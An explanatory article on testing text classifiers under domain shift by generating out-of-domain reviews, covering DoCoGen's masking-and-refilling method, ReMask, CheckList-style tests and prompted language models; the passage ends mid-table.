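# Testing text classifiers for domain shift with generated out-of-domain examples

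## Domain shift and what a generated test example is

A text classifier is a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text. Sentiment classifiers, which label a review positive or negative, are among the most common, and people usually train them on labeled reviews of one kind, such as reviews of kitchen products. Suppose an airline wants to sort its passengers' reviews, but the only classifier available was trained on kitchen reviews. One way to test whether it will work is to have a second model rewrite kitchen reviews as airline reviews, keeping the sentiment of each, and check whether the classifier still labels them correctly.

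The worry is justified. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2022), in *DoCoGen*, a paper about a generator of such rewrites, trained sentiment classifiers on 100 labelled kitchen reviews each and tested them on other domains. Averaged over 25 training runs, accuracy was 85.4% on electronics reviews, 78.6% on DVD reviews and 72.5% on airline reviews. A hundred reviews is very few, so these figures should not be applied to a classifier trained on ten thousand. The ordering is roughly what one would expect, since kitchen products have more in common with electronics than with flights.

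### Domains, and the trouble with "sharp"

"Domain" is a slippery word. The textbook version, as Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, give it, is a space of possible texts with a probability distribution $P(X)$ over them; the labels belong to a separate object, the task. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, fold the labels in, so that a domain $\mathcal{D}$ is a joint distribution $P_{\mathcal{D}}(X,Y)$ over texts $X$ and labels $Y$. Domain shift is then simply

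$$P_S(X,Y) \neq P_T(X,Y)$$

where $S$ is the source domain, which supplied the training data, and $T$ is the target domain, where the classifier has to work. The joint version suits the airline better, because more than the wording can move. Passengers write about gates and legroom, so $P(X)$ differs (covariate shift). They may also complain more often than cooks do, in which case $P(Y)$ differs too (label shift). And the same words may deserve a different label, which is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$.

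In practice, people tend to call whatever corpus they collected a domain. Ramponi and Plank point to the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of parsed English that researchers almost universally treat as newswire, although it contains reviews and some prose. Readers also disagree about where one domain ends and another begins. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had three annotators label each of 9,100 sentences with one of 11 genres. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for passages of five. All the annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?", a line of fiction, as conversation. Kitchen and airline texts are presumably easier to tell apart than textbooks and academic articles, but short texts are still harder to place than longer ones. "Arrived late and they wouldn't refund me" could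 belong to either domain, so rewriting it from one to the other wouldn't test a classifier for domain shift.

A word's sentiment can change between domains. In electronics reviews, "sharp" and "compact" signal praise and "blurry" signals complaint, as *Optimization Of Cross Domain Sentiment Analysis Using Sentiwordnet* (2014) notes, whereas video game reviewers use "hooked" and "realistic". "Sharp" is also praise for a kitchen knife, but in an airline review it more likely describes a descent or a steward's tone. A classifier that has learned to treat "sharp" as positive is likely to misread that review. *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a problem in its own right, since many words change polarity between domains and any fixed list of positive and negative words will therefore be wrong in some of them. A milder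 problem occurs when the useful source words never appear in the target domain, which leaves the classifier with little to go on.

A spurious correlation is a link between a text feature and the label that holds in one domain or sample but fails elsewhere. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, trace such links to another factor that is informative about both the text and the label in the training data. Product type could be one such factor. If most of the knives in the training set happened to be good and most of the blenders bad, "serrated" would predict praise even if no reviewer meant it as praise.

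"Serrated" and "sharp" are different cases, however. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary for the right answer but not enough to determine it, such as negation words when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Balancing the training data helps with irrelevant features. With necessary ones, it did not make performance stable, and removing the feature from the model's internal representation made performance significantly worse. Likewise, someone rewriting a review can drop "serrated" without loss, but to replace "sharp" they must decide what would be equal praise of a flight.

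### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, offer a way to say which part of a text has moved. They split the features of a text $x$ into background features $\phi_b(x)$ and semantic features $\phi_s(x)$, with

$$p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x)), \qquad p(\phi_s(x) \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x)).$$

Knowing that a review is negative helps you predict its semantic features but not its background features (topic, style, formality). Going from film reviews to book reviews is mainly a background shift, since "book" replaces "movie" while "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise. Semantic shift dominates when the classes themselves change, for example when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers and has no category for it.

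If the airline wants to separate praise from complaints, it faces mostly a background shift, and a rewritten kitchen review is a reasonable test example. If it also wants a third category for refund claims, rewriting kitchen reviews won't help with that category, because neither the kitchen classifier nor the reviews have a label for it.

"Mostly" is needed because, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge, both shifts often happen at once. They assume that the two sets of features are disjoint and independent, and they classify each pair of datasets by the more prominent shift. "Sharp" fits neither category, since it is semantic for knives and possibly close to background for flights. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, add a third category, biased features, which have no real bearing on the label but which a classifier learned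 to treat as predictive from its training set. "Serrated" would be one. A pure background shift should not harm a classifier that relies on semantic features alone, so the harm has to come from biased features or from sentiment words that don't carry the same sentiment in the new domain.

Domain shift sometimes barely lowers accuracy. Arora and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on IMDB film reviews, and it scored 95.5% on held-out IMDB reviews and 95.4% on Yelp business reviews. When they trained it on Yelp and tested it on IMDB, accuracy fell by 5.0 points.

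### Why write test reviews when real ones exist

The most obvious reason to generate test examples is that real ones often have no labels. Ramponi and Plank observe that a target domain may have abundant unlabelled text but no labelled text, and Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, called it impractical to annotate a corpus for every domain of interest. An airline, for example, can download thousands of passenger reviews but would still have to pay people to label them.

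The other reason, which applies even to an airline with plenty of labels, is that real domains differ in many respects at once, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which difference caused it. Length and writing style are one possible cause. The IMDB classifier lost only a tenth of a point on Yelp, where the topic is different, but 6.3 points on SST-2, which also consists of film reviews but much shorter ones. Part of that loss isn't due to shift, because SST-2 is somewhat harder than IMDB. Even a classifier trained on SST-2 reached only 93.8% there.

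Difficulty also varies among products. *What's in a Domain?* (Li, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018) reprints older results in which classifiers trained and tested on the same product type scored 87.7% on kitchen goods and 82.4% on books, a gap of about five points without any domain shift. Two measures described later, the source drop and the target drop, help distinguish a harder target from a real failure to transfer. Class balance and formatting can also change between domains. Most of the airline reviews in the *DoCoGen* experiments open with a sentence of flight details, which the experimenters removed before doing anything else.

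Rewriting existing examples for a new domain keeps most other properties of the test set constant. For example, a hundred kitchen reviews, half of them negative, become a hundred airline reviews with the same share of negatives, about the same length and about the same structure of complaint. If accuracy falls, there are fewer possible causes. But rewriting also adds one: the text now comes from a model, so the classifier may make errors because of patterns in the generator's writing rather than the change of domain.

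### The domain counterfactual

The ideal version of such a rewrite is a domain counterfactual. In the *DoCoGen* paper, Calderon and colleagues start from a labelled example $(x, y)$ drawn from a domain $\mathcal{D}$, choose a destination domain $\mathcal{D}'$, and ask for a text $x'$ such that

$$x' \sim P_{\mathcal{D}'}(X \mid Y = y) \quad \text{and} \quad x' \simeq_{\mathcal{D}'} x.$$

The left-hand condition requires $x'$ to be a plausible text from the new domain with the old label. If the cook who wrote $x$ was dissatisfied, $x'$ must be something a dissatisfied passenger might write. Any real negative airline review satisfies this condition. The right-hand condition makes $x'$ a counterfactual of this particular $x$ by requiring the two to match in everything except domain.

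Much depends on the relation $\simeq_{\mathcal{D}'}$, but it has no formula. The authors describe the aim as coherent, human-like text with everything but the domain held equal, and a reader has to judge whether a given pair meets it. Everything else can't literally be equal. One of their kitchen reviews complains that a comfortable, solid knife arrived with a slightly bent blade, and their generator's electronics version complains that an iPod is comfortable in the hand but slightly flimsy. Both reviews are negative, which is all the test strictly needs, but the strength of the complaint may well have changed, and a milder complaint is harder to classify in any domain. Several different $x'$ could also serve equally well for one $x$.

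Two other kinds of artificial test text look similar and do different work. Invented examples show the contrast:

| Kind of text | Example | What changed | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The pan came late and the handle was loose. | – | negative |
| Domain counterfactual | The flight came in late and the armrest was loose. | domain | negative |
| Label-flipping counterfactual | The pan came early and the handle was firm. | sentiment | positive |
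| Template sentence | I didn't love the pan. | new text | negative |

Label-flipping counterfactuals are an older idea than domain counterfactuals. Annotators edit a review as little as they can to reverse its sentiment, leaving the topic unchanged. Feder and colleagues call a test with such examples a sensitivity test, because the prediction should change. Domain counterfactuals belong to invariance tests, where the prediction should stay the same. Arora and colleagues would class label flipping as a semantic shift, and their measurements show that little else in the text changes. They scored each text by how improbable it was under a language model trained on the original data, then checked how well that score distinguished new texts from old, with 50 as chance and 100 as perfect. The result was 53.5 for label-flipped IMDB reviews against ordinary ones, compared with 77.9 to 98.9 between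 real sentiment datasets.

Each test detects failures that the other misses. For example, a classifier that outputs "negative" for everything passes any invariance test but fails on the first label-flipped complaint.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a method and software tool for testing specific abilities. The tester writes a pattern such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and lists words for each slot, and the software produces every combination. The resulting short sentences, whose labels are known, are called minimum functionality tests. CheckList also includes invariance tests, which make a change that shouldn't matter (a typo, another city), and directional tests, which make a change that should move the prediction in a particular direction, such as adding "You are lame" to a tweet at an airline. Google's commercial sentiment service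 failed 20.8% of the cases in which only a place name changed, and its output became noticeably *more* positive in 34.6% of the cases in which an insult was added.

A failure on a template test shows exactly what went wrong. A domain counterfactual changes a dozen words at once, so a failure on one can be linked to the domain in general but not to a particular word. However, template failures don't show how a model performs in ordinary use. RoBERTa, trained on SST-2 with 94.8% accuracy, failed 81.8% of the tests built from short neutral sentences like "The company is Australian". Much of that failure rate seems to reflect a change of classes rather than a broken model, because SST-2 has only positive and negative labels and the testers counted mid-range probabilities as neutral.

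### Three questions

A tester has to decide what they want to find out before generating examples. At least three goals are possible, and each calls for different examples and scores.

One test measures whether a classifier's prediction stays the same when only the domain changes. It uses pairs made up of an original text and its domain counterfactual, and the score is the share of pairs on which the prediction flips. As Ribeiro and colleagues say of invariance tests generally, no labels are needed, because the test compares two predictions. The rewrite must preserve the sentiment, though, or a flip may be correct. A pair also counts as stable when the classifier makes the same wrong prediction on both texts.

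*How accurate will the classifier be in the target domain?* Here the examples have to resemble what passengers really send, in their real proportions, with labels, and the score is accuracy. Even flawless counterfactuals fall short of this. Write $a(y)$ for the classifier's accuracy on airline reviews with label $y$. Rewritten kitchen reviews keep the kitchen's class balance, so at best they measure the first of these quantities when the airline cares about the second:

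$$\sum_y P_S(y)\,a(y) \qquad \text{against} \qquad \sum_y P_T(y)\,a(y).$$

Suppose the classifier gets 90% of positive airline reviews right and 60% of negative ones. If the test examples are generated from an even split of positive and negative kitchen reviews, the measured accuracy is 75%. If 70% of real airline reviews are negative, the true accuracy is 69%. Reweighting corrects this difference if the airline's class balance is known. But each $x'$ is still generated from a kitchen review, so the test may miss complaints that are common in airline reviews and have no kitchen counterpart, such as lost luggage. Calderon and colleagues (2023) class counterfactuals as synthetic shifts, which they consider helpful for diagnosis but a poor guide to real-world robustness.

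*Can any domain be found where the classifier fails?* Answering this takes a search rather than a sample. CAT-Gen, for instance, tries out product categories to find one that makes the classifier err. The natural score is how often the search succeeds, reported with the number of attempts, since a long enough search will probably break almost any classifier. If a search makes the classifier fail on 40 of 100 kitchen reviews, the airline can't conclude that the classifier will get 40% of its passengers' reviews wrong, because the search could pick the most damaging domain for each review. The survey by Li and colleagues finds much the same division in the research literature. Work on adversarial attacks reports success rates and numbers of queries, while work on domain generalisation reports ordinary accuracy on existing text from other domains. The survey also notes that methods which help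 against one type of unfamiliar text sometimes make a model worse on another, so a good result on one question doesn't guarantee a good result on the next.

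## Rewriting a review by masking and refilling its domain words

DoCoGen, a generator that Calderon and colleagues published in 2022, first blanks out the words that tie a review to its domain, such as "knife" and "blade". A language model then fills the blanks with words from the destination domain. The rest of the review, including most of the words that express the opinion, is supposed to stay the same.

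Calderon and colleagues built DoCoGen to make training data. They trained a sentiment classifier on only 100 labelled reviews from one domain, plus 16 rewrites of each review, four for each of four domains (including its own). Each rewrite kept the original's label. A classifier trained on the same complaint about a knife, an iPod and a flight should rely less on kitchen vocabulary.

The same rewrites can also test a classifier. The DoCoGen paper notes that counterfactuals can be used to estimate how much a variable affects a model's predictions or to reduce that effect, and it uses them to reduce it. A tester uses them to estimate the effect, with labelled reviews that the classifier has never seen. By default, the code that Calderon and colleagues released rewrites the test portion of a dataset as well as the training and validation portions. DoCoGen learns from unlabelled text alone, so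 it can use the airline's reviews even though they have no labels.

Bad rewrites do less harm in training than in testing, though. One bad rewrite among 16 adds a little noise to a training set, but bad rewrites in a test set make the score itself wrong. If the sentiment flips in 10 of 100 test rewrites, a perfect classifier scores 90%.

### Which words to mask

For each word $w$, DoCoGen counts the unlabelled reviews that contain it in each domain $\mathcal{D}$, and turns the counts into shares:

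$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid w) \propto \frac{\#_{w \mid \mathcal{D}} + \alpha}{n_{\mathcal{D}}}$$

Here $\#_{w \mid \mathcal{D}}$ is the count, $n_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the number of unlabelled reviews in the domain, and $\alpha$ is a smoothing constant that stops a rare word from looking more domain-specific than it is. Dividing by $n_{\mathcal{D}}$ accounts for differences in collection size. Calderon and colleagues had 39,454 unlabelled reviews for airlines and 13,154 for electronics.

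The affinity of a word to a domain is

$$\rho(w, \mathcal{D}) = P(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\left(1 - \frac{H(D \mid w)}{\log N}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of domains and $H(D \mid w)$ is the entropy of the word's shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread. A word that is equally common everywhere has entropy $\log N$, so the bracket is 0. A word found in one domain only has entropy 0, so the bracket is 1.

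The masking score for a rewrite from $\mathcal{D}$ to $\mathcal{D}'$ is the difference between two affinities:

$$m(w, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}') = \rho(w, \mathcal{D}) - \rho(w, \mathcal{D}')$$

DoCoGen masks every word that scores above a threshold $\tau$, which the paper sets at 0.08. Because the bracketed term is the same for every domain, the score is the difference between the word's source share and its destination share, multiplied by that term.

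Suppose the four domains are kitchen, electronics, airline and DVD, and four words have these (invented) smoothed shares:

| Word | Kitchen | Electronics | Airline | DVD | Bracket | Score, kitchen to electronics | Score, kitchen to airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blade | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.719 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| comfortable | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.058 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
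| cord | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.265 | 0 | 0.11 |
| sharp | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.233 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

For "blade", the entropy is 0.389 in natural logarithms and $\log 4$ is 1.386, so the bracketed term is $1 - 0.389/1.386 = 0.719$. The kitchen affinity is then 0.647 and the electronics affinity 0.058, which gives a score of 0.59, so DoCoGen masks the word. "Comfortable" has an entropy of 1.305 and a bracketed term of only 0.058. Its score for kitchen to electronics is 0.003, and DoCoGen would leave the word unmasked for any pair of domains because no score can exceed the bracketed term.

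"Cord" shows why the formula subtracts the second affinity. Toasters and televisions both have cords, so the word can stay in a rewrite for electronics, but it must be masked in a rewrite for the airline. "Sharp" is masked in both cases. The score cannot distinguish an opinion word like "sharp" from the name of an object like "blade".

DoCoGen applies the same procedure to phrases. It masks single words first, then two-word phrases, then three-word phrases, skipping any phrase that contains a masked word. In the paper's example of converting an airline review to the kitchen domain, DoCoGen masks "entertainment" but not "system". The phrase "entertainment system" scores above 0.08, but DoCoGen skips it because "entertainment" is already masked, and "system" alone scores too low. Before counting, DoCoGen reduces words to their stems, so "blade" and "blades" count as one word. Any word or phrase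 that occurs in fewer than ten unlabelled reviews scores zero and is never masked.

Calderon and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.08 because more than 80% of the examples changed domain successfully at that value. This doesn't guarantee that the threshold preserves sentiment well, so a tester could reasonably try others.

The amount of masking depends heavily on the pair of domains. On average, DoCoGen masked 21% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) when turning kitchen reviews into electronics reviews, 30% when turning kitchen reviews into airline reviews, and 38% when turning airline reviews into kitchen reviews. This makes results for different target domains harder to compare. If a kitchen classifier does worse on the airline rewrites than on the electronics ones, the cause could be that the airline domain is more distant or that the generator wrote more of the text.

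### How the gaps get new words

The second step uses T5, a pretrained model that generates one text from another. Its input is the masked review, preceded by a *domain orientation vector*, which specifies the domain of the output. The vector is a list of numbers in the same format that T5 uses to represent a word.

Each domain has four such vectors. Calderon and colleagues initialize them with T5's representations of the domain's name and three words typical of it, then adjust them during training. The words are "kitchen", "dishwasher", "pan" and "oven" for the kitchen domain, and "electronics", "ipod", "router" and "software" for electronics. Having several vectors lets DoCoGen write several versions of one review. For example, it turned a passenger's praise of a flight crew into four film reviews. All four open with "It was a fantastic movie", but the version made with the "actor" vector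 continues with the actors and the "plot" version with the plots.

No collection exists of kitchen reviews paired with their airline equivalents, so T5 can't learn the task from examples of it. It learns from a substitute:

1. DoCoGen takes an unlabelled review, say of a saucepan, and masks it as if it were going to another domain chosen at random. It masks a further 5% of the training text as noise.
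2. It puts one of the kitchen's own vectors in front, drawn at random from the domain's name and those of its typical words that appear in the review.
3. T5 tries to restore the original review, and training adjusts both T5 and the vectors to make the restoration more accurate.

After 20 passes through about 104,000 reviews from the four domains, T5 has learned which words go with which vectors. To turn a kitchen review into an electronics review, DoCoGen masks the kitchen words and supplies an electronics vector. This pairing did not occur in training, but Calderon and colleagues expected the link between vector and vocabulary to hold anyway. They chose the version of the model whose output an automatic domain classifier most often assigned to the intended domain.

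This training rewards T5 for recovering the missing words, not for preserving an opinion. When one of those words was the reviewer's verdict, T5 has to predict it from the remaining text. If that text is full of complaints, the prediction will probably be negative.

The procedure supplies a useful control with almost no extra work. The training task is in effect a same-domain rewrite, and four of the 16 rewrites that DoCoGen makes for each training review are in the review's own domain. A tester can compare a kitchen-to-kitchen rewrite with the kitchen-to-airline one to see how much of the classifier's error comes from the rewriting alone. However, the control is milder than a change of domain, because same-domain masking covered 15% to 17% of the tokens, compared with 20% to 38% when the domain changed.

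### Limits on the output

DoCoGen also restricts what T5 may write. A token is allowed if it occurs in the original review, or if it is characteristic of the destination, which means that

$$\max_i\, m(w, \mathcal{D}', \mathcal{D}_i) > \tau$$

so that its score for the destination against at least one other domain exceeds the threshold. Read literally, this rule has an awkward side effect. "Terrible" is about equally common in every domain, so it scores near zero, and T5 couldn't use it unless the original reviewer had. General words of praise and blame would be missing exactly where a masked opinion needs replacing. The published rewrites contain ordinary words such as "they" that neither condition seems to allow, so the authors may have applied the rule more loosely than they describe it.

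An optional filter then discards poor rewrites. A domain classifier trained on human-written reviews predicts the domain of each rewrite, and the filter drops any that the classifier doesn't assign to the destination domain. It also drops rewrites that have fewer than four words or share less than 25% of their words with the original. These checks cover only domain and form, so a rewrite that turns a complaint into a compliment can pass them all.

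Filtering also changes which reviews are in the test. In the paper's second task, labeling the intent of messages on technical forums, many messages had little domain-specific content, and the filter tended to remove their rewrites. The same will happen to short, general reviews. A tester should therefore report how many rewrites the filter removed, and should compute the classifier's accuracy on the originals using only those whose rewrites survived, so that both accuracies cover the same set of reviews.

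Truncation causes a similar problem. Calderon and colleagues cut each review to its first 96 tokens, and the median labelled review had 89 words. Since punctuation counts as tokens and words often split into several, about half of the reviews probably lost their endings, where reviewers often put their verdict. The fair comparison is between the rewrite and the truncated original, and someone should check that the latter still supports its label.

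The authors' code for DoCoGen includes a simplified single-script version that requires only texts and their domains. By default it rewrites 16 examples, which is enough to see whether the output looks sensible but far too few for a test.

### The knife and the iPod

The review of the bent knife, mentioned earlier as an example of a domain counterfactual, shows how the parts work together. The original has 40 words, and DoCoGen replaced six of them on the way to electronics:

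| In the kitchen review | In the electronics review | What happened to the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| knife (first mention) | product | unchanged |
| knife (second mention) | ipod | unchanged |
| solid | very easy to use | still praise, but for something else |
| blade | ipod | the fault moves from a part to the whole |
| bent | flimsy | damage becomes weak construction |
| condition | shape | unchanged |

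The iPod presumably comes from the orientation vectors, since "ipod" is one of the four words used for the electronics vectors. The rewrite keeps "comfortable", as in the worked example, and also keeps "Quality Control was poor" and the closing complaint that the product is not in the state the buyer expected. The result is a believable negative review, though it is slightly odd that the writer noticed the flimsiness "when I got it new", which makes more sense for a bent blade.

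A tester needs to look at which words the rewrite keeps. Calderon and colleagues note that their rewrites tend to preserve *pivots*, words that matter to the label and are frequent in several domains. When DoCoGen turned a film review into an airline review, it kept "excellent" and "important" but replaced "interesting" and "well-paced" with "professional" and "well-groomed". This is intended for training, because a classifier that sees both versions learns to rely on "excellent".

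Masking and refilling only the domain words makes test examples that are easier than real ones. A kitchen classifier can label the iPod review correctly from the word "poor", which is common in its training data. A real passenger might write "Four hours on the tarmac and one cup of water", which is clearly a complaint but contains no word that a kitchen classifier would have learned to treat as negative. So a classifier that passes on DoCoGen's rewrites may still fail on real airline reviews. A failure on the rewrites is stronger evidence than a pass, provided that the rewrite still has the right label.

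### When the rewrite goes wrong

The label is most likely to become wrong when reviewers praise or criticize in the domain's own vocabulary. *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees* gives the examples of "tasty" for food and "thrilling" for films. A frequency-based score will tend to mask both words, for the same reason that it masks "blade".

*ReMask* (Hong, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023), which tries to repair DoCoGen's masking, gives an example of frequency masking removing sentiment words. An airline passenger calls the pre-ordered Irish breakfast "delicious" and ends the review with "recommended". Both words are masked when the review is to be rewritten as a kitchen review. "Delicious" is masked because passengers comment on meals, while the kitchen reviews are about pans and appliances. "Recommended" is probably masked because airline reviewers habitually end with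 it. The masked text still describes something as reasonably priced but no longer identifies it, so T5 has little sign that the review is positive.

DoCoGen can also miss a domain word. Hong and colleagues cite "tearjerker", a film word that it left in place. It also kept the surname of Peter Tolan, whom a DVD reviewer credits with improving the television series *Rescue Me*. The rewrites praise an oven improved by "chef Tolan" and a router improved by "ethernet tolan". The name probably occurs in fewer than ten of the unlabelled reviews, and words that rare automatically score zero. A leftover surname is unlikely to mislead a sentiment classifier, but a review that calls a toaster a tearjerker might, and its correct label would be hard to decide.

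Sometimes T5 fills a gap with the opposite opinion. One passenger in the DoCoGen paper's appendix likes the airline's connections and its choice of films, but finds the economy seat uncomfortable and the touch screen badly placed. DoCoGen rewrote the review for three domains, and the uncomfortable seat turned into praise every time:

- In the DVD version, the storyline and dialogue were "well done".
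- In the electronics version, the built-in microphone was "very nice".
- In the kitchen version, cleaning up in the dishwasher was "easy".

The passenger's "Unfortunately" was not masked, so T5 had to generate text to follow it. In the DVD version, it generated "the movie is not about a man who is buried in your soul". If the original review was labeled negative, that label is doubtful for all three rewrites, and a classifier that labels them positive may be right.

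Other rewrites keep the sentiment but don't make sense. A complaint about a fuel strike that delayed a flight by four hours became one about a strike that left the writer without a coffee maker for the night. The rewrite is still negative because phrases such as "One major problem" and "doing nothing" stayed in place, but it is not a believable kitchen review. People who rated a sample of DoCoGen's output found the intended sentiment in 80% of the rewrites, compared with 88% of untouched reviews.

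### Using a domain classifier to choose the masks

Counting words ignores context and works badly for words that are rare in the available text. Hong and colleagues keep DoCoGen's frequency masks as a first step and add two more steps that depend on a domain classifier, a model trained to predict whether a review is about kitchen goods, electronics, films or flights.

The second step looks for domain words that the counts missed. The domain classifier is a transformer, a type of model in which each layer updates its representation of a token by mixing in information from the other tokens, with *attention weights* that set how much comes from each. The classifier bases its decision on one special token. For every word $w$, Hong and colleagues measure how much the word contributes to that token in layer $l$:

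$$m_b(w; l) = \lVert \alpha_w^l\, v_w^l \rVert$$

Here $\alpha_w^l$ is the attention weight, $v_w^l$ is the vector of information that the word passes on, and the bars denote the vector's length. The weight alone could be misleading, because a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. Any word that scores above a second threshold is masked. The classifier starts from a pretrained language model, which may well associate "tearjerker" with films even if the unlabelled reviews rarely contain it.

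This step masks far too much, so the third step puts words back. With the masked text in hand, the method restores each masked token alone and records how far the classifier's probability for the source domain rises:

$$m_u(w_k) = f_d^{\mathcal{D}}(\text{text with } w_k \text{ restored}) - f_d^{\mathcal{D}}(\text{masked text})$$

It then permanently restores tokens, starting with those that reveal the least about the source domain, as long as the probability of the source domain stays below 0.4. A T5 model with a domain prompt fills the remaining gaps, much as in DoCoGen.

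When airline reviews were rewritten as kitchen reviews, the masked share of the text was 38% after the first step, 56% after the second and 33% after the third. (Hong and colleagues call these figures numbers of masks, but they appear to be percentages, since those for the first step match DoCoGen's percentages almost exactly.) For kitchen reviews rewritten as airline reviews, the shares were 30%, 40% and 39%, so in that direction the method ends up masking more than DoCoGen.

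In the review of the Irish breakfast, the third step restores "recommended" but leaves "delicious" masked. A review of a badly designed remote control says that another brand's remote "works perfectly". Frequency masking also deletes those words, but the new method keeps them. The new method also masks a name that the counts had missed, Ben Vereen, an actor mentioned in a review of a DVD of *Pippin*. The electronics rewrite of that review says that the reviewer "loved green color in the earphone", which is positive and about electronics but ungrammatical. A misspelt form of the title *Pippin* remains in the rewrite.

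### How much the extra steps help

Hong and colleagues had three doctoral students in language processing judge 60 rewrites made by the two methods from 20 reviews. The new method preserved the label in 95.0% of its rewrites and kept to the right topic in 92.5%, compared with 87.5% and 85.0% for DoCoGen. Fluency was similar, at 4.33 for the new method and 4.21 for DoCoGen on a five-point scale. These results are encouraging for testing, which depends most on label preservation, but with so few texts, a gap of 7.5 points is only a handful of rewrites.

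The authors also checked how much of the source domain was still detectable after masking. They trained a new classifier to guess the original domain from masked text alone:

| Training examples | Accuracy on DoCoGen's masked text | Accuracy on ReMask's masked text |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40.6% | 15.4% |
| 1,000 | 70.4% | 44.1% |
| 10,000 | 86.6% | 85.2% |

The first row is hard to interpret, because guessing among four equally common domains would give 25%. The last row is more informative because it shows that, with enough examples, a classifier identified the source domain about 85% of the time under either method, even though the obvious domain words were gone. Sentence length, punctuation and phrasing may all reveal the domain. A kitchen review rewritten for the airline will therefore probably keep some of the style of a kitchen review, so it tests the change of vocabulary better than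 the change of style.

Used as training data, the new rewrites gave an average accuracy of 83.5% over 12 pairs of domains, two points above DoCoGen's published average, and beat DoCoGen in ten of the pairs. The abstract of the published version, *A Robust Information-Masking Approach for Domain Counterfactual Generation*, reports an average gain of 1.7 points. The two-point comparison uses different classifiers, RoBERTa for the new rewrites and T5 for DoCoGen's published figures. With RoBERTa for both, DoCoGen averaged 80.9%, 2.6 points below the new rewrites.

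The third step appears to be essential. Without it, the average fell to 76.4%, below the 78.8% that a classifier reached with no rewrites. When half the words in a text are missing, T5 can write almost anything in their place, and the result may no longer match its label. It is less clear whether the first step is still needed. The paper reports that performance degrades without it, but the scores printed for that variant are identical, pair by pair, to those for DoCoGen with RoBERTa, which looks like a copying error.

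Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the second step can fail when a text contains many domain words, because attention is spread across so many words that few reach the threshold. The method is also slower than DoCoGen and needs more memory. A more basic limit for testers is that the third step restores only words that are weakly associated with the domain. It can restore "recommended" but not "delicious", which both expresses an opinion and indicates the domain. "Sharp" would probably stay masked for the same reason.

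### Telling the generator what the sentiment should be

One possible remedy is to give T5 the label along with the destination domain, since the tester knows that the kitchen review was negative. DoCoGen's code can already control attributes other than domain, and Calderon and colleagues mention controlling several at once as a possible extension.

*SENSESHIFT (2026)* describes a related technique for changing the sentiment of a sentence without changing the surrounding document. Each sentence carries a token that states its sentiment. During training, 40% of the text's tokens are masked, but never the sentiment tokens. This high proportion is meant to make the model depend more on the sentiment tokens and the wider context. To rewrite a sentence, the user replaces its sentiment token and masks the whole sentence, and the model writes a new one token by token. When the researchers also trained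 the model to predict the sentiment tokens, it tended to copy them instead of using them to guide the text it wrote.

A domain generator could use the same device in reverse, holding the sentiment token fixed and changing the domain. The difficulty is getting sentiment tokens for the training text. To learn how dissatisfied passengers write, the generator would need airline reviews labeled as negative, and the airline is generating test examples because it has none. The kitchen classifier could label airline reviews, but it is the classifier under test, so its mistakes about airline language would end up in the examples meant to expose them. A sentiment model from another source would avoid this problem, as long as it is reliable on airline reviews.

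Large language models can rewrite a review without masking it first. *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse (2026)* instructs a model to reverse the sentiment of a social media post while keeping its topic and informal style. This produces a label-flipping counterfactual, but an instruction can just as easily tell the model to change the domain and keep the sentiment.

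## Writing out-of-domain examples with a prompted language model

The easiest way to make the test set today is to describe the reviews you want to a general language model. You don't have to train a model or mask and refill domain words, and the quality compares well with specialised methods. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) asked models to continue a text with positive sentiment and had paid raters score the results out of 10. The Mistral model scored 8.11 with a plain one-line instruction, against at most 7.63 with methods built to steer a model's word choices. Continuations written by one of the authors scored 8.04. The margin of error was about half a point, so the exact order means little, but prompting also did best on most of their other tasks. It was weaker on structural limits such as an exact number of words, so a tester should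 count the words afterwards.

### Rewriting a review or writing a new one

A tester can ask the language model either to rewrite a kitchen review as an airline review or to write an airline review from a description alone. Rewriting produces matched pairs, so if the classifier labels the kitchen version correctly and the airline version wrongly, the tester can compare the two texts. Writing from a description also covers complaints with no kitchen counterpart, but there is no original to compare with, so the tester can measure only accuracy.

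*Gumbel Machine*, which rewrites student essays, lists three common ways to prompt for a rewrite: ask for a minimal edit, show a few worked examples, or have the model first identify the words that matter and then replace them. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) combines all three in a prompt that changes the topic of a sentence. The prompt tells the model not to make "any unnecessary changes" and includes one worked example, in which the topic changes from sports to health: "athlete" becomes "patient", "marathon" becomes "rehabilitation", and "set a new record" becomes "showed improvement".

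That last replacement is harmless in the original study, where the topic is the label. In a sentiment test it would be a fault, because a triumph has turned into mild good news. The instruction therefore has to mention the strength of the opinion as well as its direction. A full specification for the kitchen-to-airline case might look like this:

| | Rewriting a kitchen review | Writing a new airline review |
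|---|---|---|
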